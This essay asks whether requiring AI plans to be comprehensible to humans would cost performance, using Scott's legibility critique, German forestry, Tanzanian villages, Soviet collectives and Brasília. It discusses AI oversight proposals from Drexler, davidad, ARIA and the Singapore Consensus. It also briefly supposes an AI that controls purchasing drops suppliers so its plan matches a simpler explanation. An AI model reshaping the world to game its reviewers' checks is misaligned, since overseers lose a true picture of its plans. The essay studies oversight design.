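# What legibility cost in state planning, and whether requiring human-comprehensible AI plans would cost the same

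## What legibility means, and the question it raises about AI plans

A comprehensibility requirement is a rule that an AI system may carry out only plans that its human reviewers can understand. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI under human control contain something close to it. Suppose an AI system plans the supply of medicines to a region's hospitals. Its best plan might consist of thousands of small, interdependent decisions based on stock levels, roads and the habits of particular pharmacists, and no committee could follow all the reasoning. Under a comprehensibility requirement, the system would have to offer a plan the committee could follow, perhaps one delivery a week to every hospital and a fixed reserve in each. The committee could check that plan and would probably notice anything dangerous in it. The question is what the hospitals would lose by using the simpler plan.

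Requiring AI plans to be comprehensible to humans may reduce their performance very little. The main reason to suspect otherwise comes from the history of government. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that states made forests, villages, farms and cities simple enough to administer from a distance, and that this simplification destroyed local knowledge and caused failures, some of them catastrophic. If demands for understanding generally have this effect, a comprehensibility requirement would push AI systems towards brittle plans, which work under expected conditions but fail badly when conditions change. The legibility cost of a plan, a model or an answer is the performance lost because it had to be understandable. The question is how large that cost is and what it depends on.

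### Legibility, metis and high modernism

Legibility is how easily someone at a distance can read, count and check something. Scott's cases are about societies and landscapes, and the person at a distance is usually an official who wants to collect taxes or recruit soldiers.

Measurement is the plainest example. In the part of Malaysia that Scott knew best, a traveller who asked how far it was to the next village would probably be told "three rice-cookings". Everyone there knew how long the local rice takes to cook, and walkers care about how long a trip will take, which is hard to predict from miles on rough ground. In Ireland people spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", because a family that lived on milk and potatoes needed to know whether the land would feed it. Scott remarks that telling a farmer only that he is leasing twenty acres helps him about as much as telling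 a scholar that he has bought six kilograms of books.

The acre has one advantage over the cow as a measure of a farm, which is that an official who has never seen the farm can add its acres to those of ten thousand others and tax the total. Local units can't be added this way because their size varies from place to place. In eighteenth-century France, the *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil. But standard figures also leave out information, sometimes the information that matters most. Scott gives the example of a cultivator who reports that his plot yields between four and seven baskets of rice. A ten-year average of 5.6 baskets looks more exact, but it doesn't show a planner how low the yield can fall in a bad year.

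Legibility also depends on who is reading. In *The Trouble with the View from Above*, a 2010 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott gives the example of a road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have a Durham Road of their own. These names show locals where each road leads, but an ambulance dispatcher can't tell from them which road is meant, so the state calls the road Route 77. Scott treats the local names and the state's number as two variants of legibility, made for different readers. Similarly, a hospital pharmacist may be able to follow a schedule that means nothing to the minister who has to sign it, and another AI system may be able to read a plan that neither of them can understand.

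Local names and units belong to a larger body of knowledge that Scott calls metis, from the Greek for cunning or practical intelligence. People gain it by doing a thing in a particular place, and it is hard to write down as rules. Marathi farmers space their onion sets by handbreadths because the hand is already there as they move along the row. A French peasant who described a field by the days of work it took was accounting for the slope, the stones, the strength of the local draught animals and the state of the local plough in a single measure. Such knowledge goes out of date and often doesn't apply elsewhere. It also seldom appears in official records, so an official who reorganises the countryside from those records can destroy it without noticing that it was there.

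High modernism is Scott's name for strong confidence that experts can redesign society and nature on scientific principles. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism* he describes it as a muscle-bound version of the belief in progress that accompanied industrialisation in Western Europe and North America from about 1830 to the First World War. His examples range from Le Corbusier and Robert Moses to Lenin and the Shah of Iran, so the belief is not confined to one political side. Scott is most troubled that high modernists tend to rule out other sources of judgement. If science can supply a single right answer to every question about how people should farm or live, then a farmer who disagrees is simply ignorant, and the planner has no reason to consult him. An eighteenth-century tax official simplified only enough to get revenue, recruits and order, with no ambition to redesign society.

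### Four conditions for disaster

Legibility is only the first of four things that, in Scott's account, have to come together before a scheme turns into a full disaster. It comes from the administrative ordering of nature and society: the surveys, registers and standard units that let officials see what they govern. The second condition is a high-modernist ideology, the third an authoritarian state that is willing and able to use force to carry out its designs, and the fourth a society too weak to resist them. Roughly, the ordering supplies the capacity for large-scale social engineering, the ideology the desire, and the state the means, while a prostrate society leaves the ground level for building. (*Authoritarian High Modernism* has three elements where the book's introduction has four, because Scott there treats high modernism as the ambition for administrative ordering, raised to a far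 more comprehensive level.)

Scott does not condemn legibility as such, though readers often take him to. He compares state simplifications to maps. A city map that showed every pothole and bush would be nearly as large and complex as the city, and nobody could use it. A map fails only when it leaves out something its user needs. Officials cannot pay a disability benefit without a similarly simplified record of who is disabled. Scott does not idealize the illegible village either. Local lords who could not openly raise feudal dues lent grain in small baskets and took repayment in large ones, so a peasant might have welcomed a standard basket. His Cato Unbound essay also describes local elites who kept their affairs opaque to hold off the state.

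On this view, maps become dangerous through the power of the people who use them. A table of timber yields describes a forest, but a forester with the authority to replant can also use it as a plan. Foresters did this in the German forests, Scott's model case.

Anyone who invokes Scott against a comprehensibility requirement therefore has to show that his conditions apply. A committee that can reject an AI system's plan is demanding legibility, which satisfies at most the first condition. It is much less clear that the committee resembles an authoritarian state, or that anything in its position resembles a prostrate society. The committee may even stand where Scott's villagers stood, and the AI system where the planner did. Whether the critique carries over at all is a separate question, which depends partly on what the proposals require.

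### What the proposals require

Eric Drexler proposes the open agency model as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that has goals, makes plans internally and acts on them. In an open agency, separate systems do the separate jobs. Generative models (models that produce varied outputs from a prompt, as language models do) propose many different plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems criticise and compare the proposals, and people choose among them with that help. Task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a deadline, while further systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. Drexler intends the model for large undertakings, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts a single opaque agent for playing board games or driving a car.

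Drexler writes in his main text that plan descriptions are "externalized and interpretable". He qualifies this in a footnote, where he says that the descriptions have to make sense to the components that will act on them and may, "with caveats", make sense to humans as well. He adds that a plan is not a pattern of activations (the numbers that flow through a neural network as it computes), and that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. So Drexler expects plans to be readable by humans but doesn't strictly require it, and a badly explained plan is at a disadvantage when plans compete. That disadvantage could still matter a great deal. If the planning models produce a hundred plans, the selectors favour those with clear explanations, and simple plans are easier to explain clearly, then the selection will favour simple plans even without a rule requiring simplicity.

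The researcher David Dalrymple, who publishes as davidad, put a much stronger form of understanding into a draft of late 2022, and attached it to something other than the plan. As davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, sets it out, AI systems and people would first build a formal model of how the world works. Other systems would then search for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that does well in that model, and a verification program would try to prove limits on how badly the policy could go wrong. The architecture rests on several hypotheses, and two concern human understanding:

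- The world model can be accurate enough to get humanity through the period of acute danger from AI and also "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense in which people understand existing science.
- There is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures such that, if all of them stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident of existential safety.

The first hypothesis is demanding, but it doesn't require any one person to understand the whole model, just as no one person understands all of chemistry. It is in effect a bet that a world model can be made legible without losing too much, because a model simple enough for a scientific community to understand will still contain the dynamics that matter. davidad calls the hypothesis speculative, and notes that MuZero, a game-playing system that also plans with a learned model, was not trained to make its model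 interpretable.

Before deployment, people with a stake in the outcome would receive reports on what the proposed policy would bring about and where the world is heading without it, and would then decide by something like a vote. The draft deliberately does not ask them to understand how the policy itself chooses its actions, because davidad considers people's informal judgments of outcomes buggy and inconsistent, and thinks asking them to judge plans would be even worse. He answers the objection that people are also bad at reading long formal specifications by saying that the right specification may turn out to be surprisingly short, and that software companies already have engineers review enormous bodies of code. He also suggests that AI assistants could help, but warns that their output cannot replace actual understanding.

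In March 2024 he marked the draft as largely outdated. Its successor, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), is the thesis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. It gives the job of fully understanding an AI agent's real-world consequences to a "gatekeeper", itself an AI, which people build with the help of frontier systems. People keep a narrower task. In ARIA's outline of the programme's interfaces, AI assistants help them write and review world models and safety specifications, and spot-check samples of what might happen. A later version, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, centres on tools with which fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts, meaning products that come with a mathematical proof that they meet their specification. The reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, is that AI agents now write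 software far faster than anyone can check it. Across these versions, the share of the work that people must personally understand seems to have shrunk.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes closer to current practice. Its more than one hundred contributors came from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in thirteen countries. In a companion report on AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of these agents. They define the ninth, legibility, as the capacity to represent an agent's decision-making, including its planning logic, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning, in terms accessible to the companies that deploy it, the people who operate and use it, and outsiders whom its decisions affect. They distinguish this from auditability, which concerns whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. An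 agent with a complete log that nobody can understand would be auditable but not legible.

Under the principle, developers should build interfaces that combine summaries of the plan, records of tool use and indicators of compliance into a coherent account. Deployers should choose which consequential decisions the agent flags to users as they occur. An agent whose plan reviewers cannot understand has broken a guideline on explanation, but the principle does not require it to stop. In the tenth principle, on human oversight, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They would put human decisions at defined points, according to how risky and reversible an action is, and let developers relax approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

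None of these proposals contains the full comprehensibility requirement. davidad's draft requires the deepest understanding, but only of the world model and the safety criteria, and relies on a proof for the policy. Drexler is concerned with the plan itself, but treats clarity as an advantage rather than a requirement. The Singapore principle is meant for the widest audience but has the weakest sanction. The full rule would combine Drexler's focus on the plan with a firm veto. It is the version worth testing, because any loss from requiring legibility should show up most clearly there. The softer proposals could also become the full rule in practice if reviewers always reject plans they cannot follow.

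### A simplified account, a simplified plan and a simplified world

People who worry about legible plans can have different losses in mind. Suppose a cook feeds a large household, and the relative who pays for the food wants to approve the week's dinners in advance. The cook normally goes to the market each morning, buys whatever is good and cheap, uses up the previous night's leftovers, and adjusts to who turns up. Since this gives the relative no set dinners to approve, the relative asks for a list.

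The cook might write "Monday fish, Tuesday soup" and carry on as before. The list is a simplified account, a shorter description of an unchanged plan. Dinner is just as good, but the relative loses out. Their approval is worth less than it seems because the list may leave out something that would have changed their decision.

Or the cook might really adopt the list, and serve fish on Monday even when the only fish at the market is two days old. This is a simplified plan, one that ignores detail. The relative now knows exactly what will happen, but the dinners get a little worse in an ordinary week and much worse in an unusual one, which makes the plan brittle.

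The household might also fill a freezer with seven standard dinners, stop going to the market and let the kitchen garden go to weeds. The list is now accurate and reliable because the household has created a simplified world by altering reality to fit the plan. Someone who compares the dinners with the list will find nothing wrong. The household will notice the loss when the freezer breaks down and nobody remembers which stallholder sells decent fish.

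One of Scott's shortest examples of simplification is the French tax on doors and windows, which began under the Directory in the 1790s and lasted until 1917. An assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting the openings. This simplified measure changed the houses themselves, because peasants began building and renovating with as few openings as possible. Scott holds that this harmed the health of the rural population for more than a century.

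Scott describes this shift from recording the world to changing it when he writes that state fictions, backed by courts and coercion, transformed the reality they were supposed to record, though never enough to make it fit the grid. The same could happen in the kitchen. If the relative checks each dinner against the list and docks the cook's pay for every departure, the cook will start to follow the list and will eventually buy the freezer. An AI system that plans a region's medicines could also change the supply to suit the explanation if it controls the purchasing. Its operators might ask only for a clearer explanation of the deliveries, and the system could respond by dropping suppliers until the plan fits on a page.

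## The German forests: Scott's model case and what historians say of it

Scott uses one case, the forests of the German states, to trace the whole process by which a simplified account leads to a simplified world. Between about 1765 and 1800, officials and scholars, mostly in Prussia and Saxony, developed scientific forestry, the management of forests by measurement and calculation. Scott treats it as a parable of how states and large firms see the world. He acknowledges in a note that he took most of the history from a single study by the historian Henry Lowood, so his example depends heavily on whether that history is accurate.

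### From a revenue figure to a replanted forest

Early modern treasuries valued forests mainly for income. Scott writes, with what he admits is slight exaggeration, that the crown reduced the forest to a single number, the revenue from the timber it could cut in a year. Villagers also used the forest for fodder, thatch, bedding, medicines, resin and charcoal, but the number left out these uses. This accounting had not yet changed the forest itself.

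The number was hard to get right. Foresters traditionally divided a forest into equal plots, one for each year the trees took to grow, and cut one plot a year. But the plots held different amounts of wood, because the most valuable trees were unevenly distributed and the maps were poor, so the yearly yield was too unreliable to plan a budget around. By the late eighteenth century officials also feared a wood shortage, since heavy felling had degraded many of the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden.

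Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had his assistants count the trees in a carefully surveyed sample plot. They walked across it side by side, carrying nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree they passed with a nail of the matching colour. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so the number missing of each colour at the end gave the number of trees of that size. If the plot was representative, foresters could use these counts to estimate the timber in the whole forest and, with a list of prices, the revenue from it.

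Mathematicians then calculated how much saleable wood a tree of each size contained. They started from the volume of a cone, a third of the base area times the height. By that rule, a trunk 40 centimetres across at the base and 30 metres tall holds about 1.26 cubic metres. They checked their results against real trees and produced a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, and tables of the wood to expect from trees of a given size and age under normal conditions. With these tables and a few field tests, an official could closely estimate the stock and growth of a forest he had barely visited.

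The decisive step came when foresters went from describing the forest to making it match their tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species (often to one) and planted trees of the same age in straight rows over large tracts. They favoured the Norway spruce, a hardy conifer that grows fast and yields valuable wood. At first they saw the spruce as a way to restore exhausted mixed forests, but the first crop made so much money that few tried to bring the mixture back.

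The new forest was much easier to run. Unskilled crews could work in it from written instructions, merchants could buy logs of uniform size, and foresters could test a fertiliser on stands that differed in little else. Neatness became a sign of good management in its own right, and a guard whose section looked untidy could expect trouble from the inspector. The plan never fully succeeded, because fires, storms and insects damaged the forest and villagers went on grazing their animals and taking firewood. But the spruce plantations immediately offered villagers little of the food, grazing and medicine they had got from the old forest, and the tables of timber yields did not record this loss.

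### Why the first crop grew well

A rotation, the time between planting a stand of trees and felling it, could last eighty years for these conifers. The first rotation succeeded by almost any commercial measure. It reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on forest land. Scott attributes this success to the spruce living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a very long time.

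The plantations did little to replace that soil. Foresters had removed the fallen branches and dead trunks that would have rotted into it, which also destroyed the habitat of many of the insects, birds and mammals that help to build it. They had probably also disrupted the symbiosis between fungi and roots that helps trees take up nutrients, though Scott grants that scientists still don't fully understand these processes. The next generation of spruce grew more slowly in the poorer soil.

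Uniformity also brought dangers unrelated to the soil. Insects that specialise in spruce could multiply to epidemic numbers in a forest of little else. A storm strong enough to fell one tree could fell most of its neighbours, because they were all the same age and height. In a mixed forest, a storm that fells the large old trees of one species usually spares the smaller trees and many of the other species.

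Exhausted soil lowers a plantation's growth gradually, even if the weather never changes, whereas storms and insects make it brittle because they do little damage in most years and enormous damage in a few. The best-known number in Scott's chapter describes the gradual decline, so it doesn't measure how brittle the forests were.

### Where the 20 to 30 percent comes from

Scott's figure for lost production, 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce, comes from the Munich forester Richard Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page survey published by Oregon State University's School of Forestry. Plochmann states the loss as a drop of one or two site classes, the grades by which foresters rank how well trees grow on a piece of ground, and calls it "a well known and frequently observed fact". In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann doesn't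 name any plots or regions or describe any measurements, and he warns that he can give only a simplified explanation of a very complex process. He was well placed to know, but the figure seems to be a professional's summary of experience rather than a measured average.

The dates also leave little time for a third generation. In *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (Maunder and Mason 1969), Plochmann puts the rotations of German spruce and pine at 80 to 120 years. On the shortest rotation, a forest first planted in 1800 would have started its second generation in 1880 and its third in 1960. Unless nineteenth-century foresters felled much earlier than that, hardly anyone could have watched a third generation grow up by 1968.

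Plochmann, the source of Scott's figure, also thought that the case for mixing depended on the species. German foresters had distrusted Douglas fir, an American species, because some unknown disease might one day destroy it. They therefore planted it in small groups among beech, spruce and pine, so that a stand would survive if the Douglas firs died. The precaution was sensible, but it failed because the Douglas firs grew well above their neighbours and blew down in the first strong storm. Plochmann concluded that foresters should grow the species in large pure stands, as it grows in nature after a fire. He advised mixing Japanese larch with beech, however, to protect the soil.

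The figure also can't show how much was lost through simplification, because it compares later spruce with earlier spruce rather than with the forest that would otherwise have stood there. If the first spruce crop produced 50 percent more than a mixed forest, a second crop 25 percent smaller would still produce about 13 percent more than the mixed forest (1.5 × 0.75 is about 1.13).

Measurements of growth in more recent decades complicate the claim. Pretzsch, del Río and colleagues reviewed long-term forest experiments and increment cores, thin cylinders of wood that show a tree's yearly rings, from across Europe. They found that growth trends had changed and attribute this to climate and substances deposited from the air, rather than to forest management. *Growth Reaction of Norway Spruce (Picea abies (L.) Karst.) and European Beech*, by Pretzsch and Dursky, starts from an observed increase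 in the growth of German forests. In southern Bavaria, researchers recorded spruce stands rising in site class, the reverse of the decline Plochmann described.

This evidence suggests that the decline wasn't universal or irreversible, but it doesn't refute Plochmann. Nitrogen from the air may have fertilised soils that the plantations had exhausted, hiding a decline that would otherwise have appeared. A clean test would need pure and mixed stands side by side on the same soil for at least two rotations, which would take more than a century and a half.

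### Waldsterben

Scott adds that German gained a new word, *Waldsterben* or forest death, to describe the worst cases of this decline. This appears to be wrong, or at least badly misleading, because the word became common in the 1980s for damage that people blamed on air pollution. Silver firs were losing their needles and their crowns were thinning, and at the start of the decade foresters saw similar symptoms on Norway spruce. The government responded with an action programme called "Save the Forests". In *Concept for the Conservation of Forest Genetic Resources*, Behm, Becker and colleagues cite the programme's second edition and a February 1985 resolution by the upper house of parliament calling for measures to conserve the genetic diversity of forest trees.

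Researchers in both East and West Germany looked to air pollution to explain the forest deaths of the 1980s. Thomasius, Marsch and Wollmerstadt, who wrote *A Model to Explore Responses of Spruce Stands to Air-Pollution Stress* (1989), worked in East Germany near the Ore Mountains, where foresters replanted large clearings with larch, blue spruce and lodgepole pine because these trees could tolerate the polluted air. Monoculture may have made some stands less able to cope. But silver fir also declined, and that is hard to blame on spruce monoculture because silver fir was never the planters' main tree. The forest deaths therefore shouldn't count as evidence for Scott's mechanism.

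### The quarrel among the foresters

Historians who have read the foresters' own writings find a long argument among them, whereas Scott describes scientific foresters as thinking much alike until problems in the forests proved them wrong. By the 1880s some were already warning that single-species plantations spread disease and impoverished the soil. From about that time, a movement for "biological" forest management grew in the German-speaking countries and attacked clear-cutting, monoculture and uniform rules from inside the profession. Its members thought their colleagues relied too much on mathematics and paid too little attention to conditions on the ground.

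Henrik Hesselman, who worked at Sweden's state institute for forest research from 1902 until the late 1930s, is a good example because he wanted to mix species to produce as much timber as possible, not out of romanticism. In 1905 he proposed a "fully rational" treatment of Sweden's wooded meadows, which meant growing ash, oak, maple, alder and elm together according to the light and soil each needed. After touring the continent in 1921, he wrote scornfully of plantations where the trees were lined up like soldiers. He recommended growing beech among the conifers because its leaves improved the humus, the layer of rotting matter on the forest floor. He also recommended clear-cutting in the far north, where he thought the soil needed sunlight to activate its bacteria, but opposed it elsewhere.

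Hesselman's example matters for the wider question because his plans were legible too. He published them in pamphlets for foresters and landowners, explaining why one site needed beech and another needed felling. A reader in the capital could learn the soil science needed to understand the plans, and they did not require the forest to be uniform.

A defender of Scott can answer that the critics mostly lost. They clearly lost in Sweden, where forestry turned strongly to monoculture after the Second World War, once machines had replaced horses and handsaws and fertiliser offered another way to feed the soil. In Germany the outcome was more mixed. According to *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century* (2022), foresters in some parts of the country put groups of beech back into spruce stands about a hundred years ago to protect the soil's fertility. Scott himself describes German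 foresters putting up nest boxes for birds that had lost their hollow trees, and recruiting schoolchildren to look after transplanted ant colonies. He regards such repairs as attempts to get round the loss of diversity without giving up the single crop, which seems a fair description of the work with ant colonies but a less fair one of the beech planting.

Scott's account of the state also needs some qualification. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, point out that Germany did not become a nation state until 1871, and that its forests never came under a central administration except in the Nazi period and in Communist East Germany. No single office redesigned the German forest, though even officials of a smaller state such as Saxony might have seemed distant to its villagers. Hölzl and Oosthoek agree with Scott on the larger point, since they describe modern forestry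 as closely tied to state building and as a way of gaining control over land and people.

### Mixed stands and the drought of 2018

Whether a mixture grows more wood than a single species is a separate matter from who argued for it. Foresters start from a simple expectation. If two species would produce *p*₁ and *p*₂ on their own on the same site, and they take up shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of a mixed stand, then without any interaction between them the stand should produce

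*p* = *m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂.

A mixed stand overyields when it grows more wood than its species' yields in pure stands would predict, usually because the species use light, water or soil in different ways and so compete less. Suppose pure spruce would grow 12 cubic metres per hectare a year and pure beech 8. An even mixture should then grow 10. If it grows 11, it overyields by 10 percent, but an owner who replaces pure spruce with it still gets less wood than before. It can therefore be true both that mixing raises growth and that spruce pays better.

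The evidence fits this picture. Exaly's *Hans Pretzsch*, an index of that forest scientist's publications, lists a 2022 paper on how mixing, stand density and water supply can increase overyielding (the extra growth of mixed stands over pure ones) in Central Europe. Dudelis, in a student thesis, compared a mixture of spruce and birch with pure spruce on fertile ground in north-eastern Latvia. In his simulations the mixed stand produced 19 percent less spruce over a 60-year rotation and 15 percent less over 80 years. But keeping the birch as a shelter over the young spruce might produce more wood in total. One Latvian site can't settle much about Germany, but it shows that the comparison can depend on whether the owner counts only the spruce or all the wood.

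Growth averages also leave out the bad years, and Germany has had several since 2018. Drought weakened spruce across much of the country, and bark beetles killed it on a large scale. A Thünen Institute report on a 2019 meeting of forest geneticists in Dresden describes the dry, warm year of 2018 as a challenge for forest owners in large parts of Germany. The dead plantations could be read as confirming Scott's prediction.

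There were at least three causes, though: the drought, the choice of species, and uniformity. Foresters have planted Norway spruce on six to seven million hectares of Europe where it doesn't grow naturally, and many of those places are too warm or too dry for it. To isolate the effect of uniformity, one would compare a pure spruce stand with a mixture of spruce and beech on the same kind of site in the same drought. The drought would weaken the spruce in both stands, but in the mixed one the beetles would have further to go between spruces, and the beeches might still be standing even if every spruce died. Only the difference between the two stands would be due to uniformity, and it can't be calculated from a national total of dead spruce.

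Some foresters would put more weight on where spruce is planted than on whether it is mixed with other species. Volmer (2017), writing for a German forest research institute the year before the drought, expected that enough suitable sites for spruce would remain even in a changing climate. Pretzsch and Dursky's simulations are compatible with that view. In them, strong climate change could turn the recent rise in growth into severe losses, but responses varied widely between spruce stands.

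### Revenue, legibility and the long delay

Even if monoculture did all the harm that Scott attributes to it, legibility was only one of the reasons for planting it. Powers (1999) describes a wood crisis across much of eighteenth-century Europe, and a fast-growing conifer was an obvious response. Hölzl and Oosthoek advise some caution about the crisis, because forestry's own historians liked to argue that overuse had made scientific forestry necessary. The treasury and private owners also wanted money. The plantations that annoyed Hesselman included pure conifer stands on old beech land in southern Sweden. These may have been planted by farmers, who didn't need a legible forest to know what they owned. Scott concedes that commercial and bureaucratic logic were synonymous in this instance.

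An owner interested only in revenue could choose to plant pure spruce even if he knew it would exhaust the soil. German writers were comparing the profitability of different ways of managing a forest by the 1760s, and in 1849 Martin Faustmann published a formula that values forest land by all its future harvests, each discounted at compound interest. At 3 percent a year, a sum due in 80 years is worth about 9 percent of the same sum today. If harvests come every 80 years, the second counts for about 9 percent as much as the first on planting day, so a second harvest that is 25 percent smaller costs the owner the equivalent of a little over 2 percent of the first. He would still gain by planting pure spruce if it raised the first harvest by 3 percent.

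That owner would not have misread his forest. But the forest scientists' declared aim was the greatest possible *constant* volume of wood, and by that standard a decline in the second generation was a failure. Legibility is probably more to blame for the details of how the forests were managed. The price of spruce may explain why foresters planted so much of it, but not why an inspector cared whether the forest floor was tidy. The tidying removed much of what would have fed the soil.

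We can't tell from the German forests how often simplification fails, because nobody has counted the plantations that kept growing well. But their history is a believable account of how a simplified plan can succeed for a lifetime by using up something its makers never measured. Anyone who judged spruce at the first harvest, after eighty years of good results, would have approved of it. Plochmann, who thought a good deal about this delay, told Maunder and Mason that one mistake in a hundred years could ruin the result, so foresters were right to be conservative.

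## Planned villages, collective farms and new cities

Foresters could wait eighty years to learn that something was wrong with a spruce plantation, but twentieth-century governments that reorganised villages, farms and cities usually ran into trouble within a few years, partly because people could leave or quietly ignore the plan. Scott's main evidence about human societies comes from three such schemes: compulsory villages in Tanzania, collective farms in the Soviet Union, and Brasília, Brazil's new capital. Their harms range from a deserted public square to millions of deaths, so comparing them gives some idea of how much harm came from legibility and how much from other causes.

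### Tanzania, 1973–76

Most Tanzanian farmers in the 1960s lived in scattered homesteads near their fields. Julius Nyerere, the country's first president, thought this kept them poor. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (DeLong, 1999), a review of Scott's book, quotes Nyerere explaining that people had to live in villages before the country could use tractors or provide schools, hospitals and clean water. Villages would also make it easier to levy taxes and direct farming. Nyerere was prepared to make farmers grow a set acreage of a crop until they saw the benefit for themselves.

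Planners put many of the new villages along the all-weather roads, which they could see on their maps. The maps didn't show why people had settled far apart. A family living beside its field could guard the crop and notice pests early, and herders kept their cattle spread out because a large herd in one place would ruin the grazing.

Nyerere at first relied mainly on persuasion and said nobody should be forced into a village. Progress was slow, and in late 1973 he made the move compulsory, with a deadline of 1976. Officials and militia loaded families onto trucks, and in some districts they burned the old houses so nobody could go back. The campaign moved about five million people, roughly a third of the population. By then the ruling party had dissolved the Ruvuma Development Association, a federation of some fifteen villages that had chosen to farm communally and ran their own affairs.

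Many families ended up on poor soil, or on land unsuited to the crops they knew. They lived far from their fields, and crowding helped cholera and livestock diseases spread. Scott reports that about 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land that could not support permanent cultivation, and that the government had to import large amounts of food between 1973 and 1975. Nyerere remarked that the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family. But there was also a drought in those years, so villagization can't explain all of the imports. The distance between the new houses and the old fields is better evidence against the scheme, because drought could not have caused it.

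Nyerere's argument about services had some merit. Primary schooling expanded to become nearly universal around 1980, and compact villages probably made that cheaper. Farmers resisted the rest of the plan by running away, trading unofficially, smuggling, and following officials' orders as slowly as possible. DeLong notes that Scott credits this resistance and the weakness of the Tanzanian state with making villagization less destructive than it might have been.

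### The Soviet countryside

In the late 1920s Soviet officials did not know how much grain the country's roughly 25 million peasant households held. Peasants had divided up the landlords' estates during the revolution, and village communes periodically reallocated the land in narrow strips. The blog Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Seeing Like a State* reprints Scott's description of one Russian village, Novoselok, where a household might have ten to fifteen strips. These were spread over every kind of soil and terrain around the village, so that a bad year on one kind of ground would not ruin the household. A tax official would have needed months to work out how much that household could spare.

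The collective farm, or kolkhoz, replaced the strips with large fields under a chairman who answered to the state. The government could now set delivery quotas for about a quarter of a million farms instead of negotiating with 25 million households. Those households lost the insurance that scattered strips had provided, and much of their reason to look after animals that now belonged to the collective.

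The Soviet government enforced collectivisation with extreme violence. It sent some 25,000 urban workers to the villages to organise the farms, and in 1930 and 1931 it deported about 1.8 million people as kulaks, supposedly rich peasants who exploited their neighbours. A law of August 1932 allowed courts to impose the death penalty for stealing collective property, even a few ears of grain. When hunger spread, officials went on collecting grain from starving districts, and the government exported more than a million tonnes in 1932 alone.

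Scott gives a range of three or four million to more than 20 million deaths, and thinks the higher estimates have gained credibility. DeLong, reporting the same passage, puts the high estimates at 10 million or so. Most demographic estimates for the famine of the early 1930s fall between about five and nine million, so the top of Scott's range is probably too high. The number of cattle fell by almost half between 1928 and 1933, and grain yields stagnated for decades.

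Collectivization was more successful as a way of controlling the countryside. Scott observes that the state could now decide what farmers planted, hold down their pay and take as much of the harvest as it wanted. Stalin therefore got much of what he was after, so whether the scheme failed depends on whose aims it is judged by.

Peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and resisted so widely in early 1930 that Stalin temporarily retreated. More than half of all households had nominally joined a collective by March, but most of them left within months, before the government resumed the pressure. The government also had to let each household keep a small plot. In the late 1930s these plots covered about 4 percent of the sown land and produced roughly a fifth of farm output. These figures somewhat overstate the plots' productivity, since households fed their animals partly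 on fodder from the collective, but the country could hardly have fed itself without the plots.

### Brasília

Brasília's planners started with a nearly empty plateau, so they had few existing arrangements to misunderstand. The government of President Juscelino Kubitschek began construction in 1956 and inaugurated the city in 1960. Lúcio Costa won the design competition against 25 other entries, and Oscar Niemeyer designed the main public buildings.

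The anthropologist James Holston, in *The Modernist City* (1989), traces the design of new cities such as Brasília to CIAM, an international congress of modern architects in which Le Corbusier was the leading figure. CIAM's Athens Charter reduced a city to four functions (housing, work, recreation and traffic), and a later meeting added a public core. Each function was to have its own sector. Brasília follows this plan closely. Two main roads cross, with housing blocks of uniform height along one and offices along the other, and a lake and green belt provide recreation. Le Corbusier had drawn very similar cities in 1922 and 1930. The 1933 congress behind the charter studied 33 cities, none of them in South America, though Le Corbusier presented his own plans for Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo.

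This scheme left out the ordinary street, where Brazilians in older cities shopped, talked and ran into people they knew. Scott compares meeting a friend in the vast Plaza of the Three Powers to meeting someone in the Gobi desert, and adds that the friends would have nothing to do there.

The planners also failed to provide for the people who built the city. According to Places Journal's *Brasília and the Populist Frontier*, roughly 40,000 people lived on site during the first phase of construction. The state company running the work reserved its camps for state employees, mostly engineers, architects and contractors. It meant to clear the first camp, Vila Planalto, after the inauguration, but the camp is still there. Cidade Livre, a settlement of shops and services founded in 1956, also survived. ArchDaily describes how its residents and merchants fought off the planned demolition and won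 the right to stay.

Holston treats these victories as part of a longer pattern. The government recruited workers from all over Brazil but gave most of them no right to live in the city they were building. They occupied land, formed associations and pressed for legal plots, and the government granted them plots in satellite towns far from the centre. People who arrived too late or did not qualify for a plot then occupied land too. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in settlements the planners had not foreseen, while the central city had less than half of the 557,000 residents they had expected. Much of the central city's workforce commuted from these settlements.

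The government kept the centre exclusive mainly through its control of housing, which it allocated largely to public employees. *Utopian Methods in Brasilia, Brazil* reports that the market began to exclude poorer residents at the end of the 1960s, when the state sold the apartments and they could no longer afford to stay. The satellite towns were partly planned too. According to ArchDaily, planners gave them sectors and superblocks, which their inhabitants then adapted.

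Brasília hardly counts as a failure compared with the other two cases. Sánchez-Cuenca (2013) notes that it has the highest income per head of Brazil's major cities, though government salaries probably explain much of that. He also describes Sol Nascente, an enormous informal settlement 26 kilometres west of the centre with very little sewerage, rubbish collection or healthcare. Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo didn't follow Costa's plan and also have poor settlements, so the plan more likely caused the distance between rich and poor than the poverty itself.

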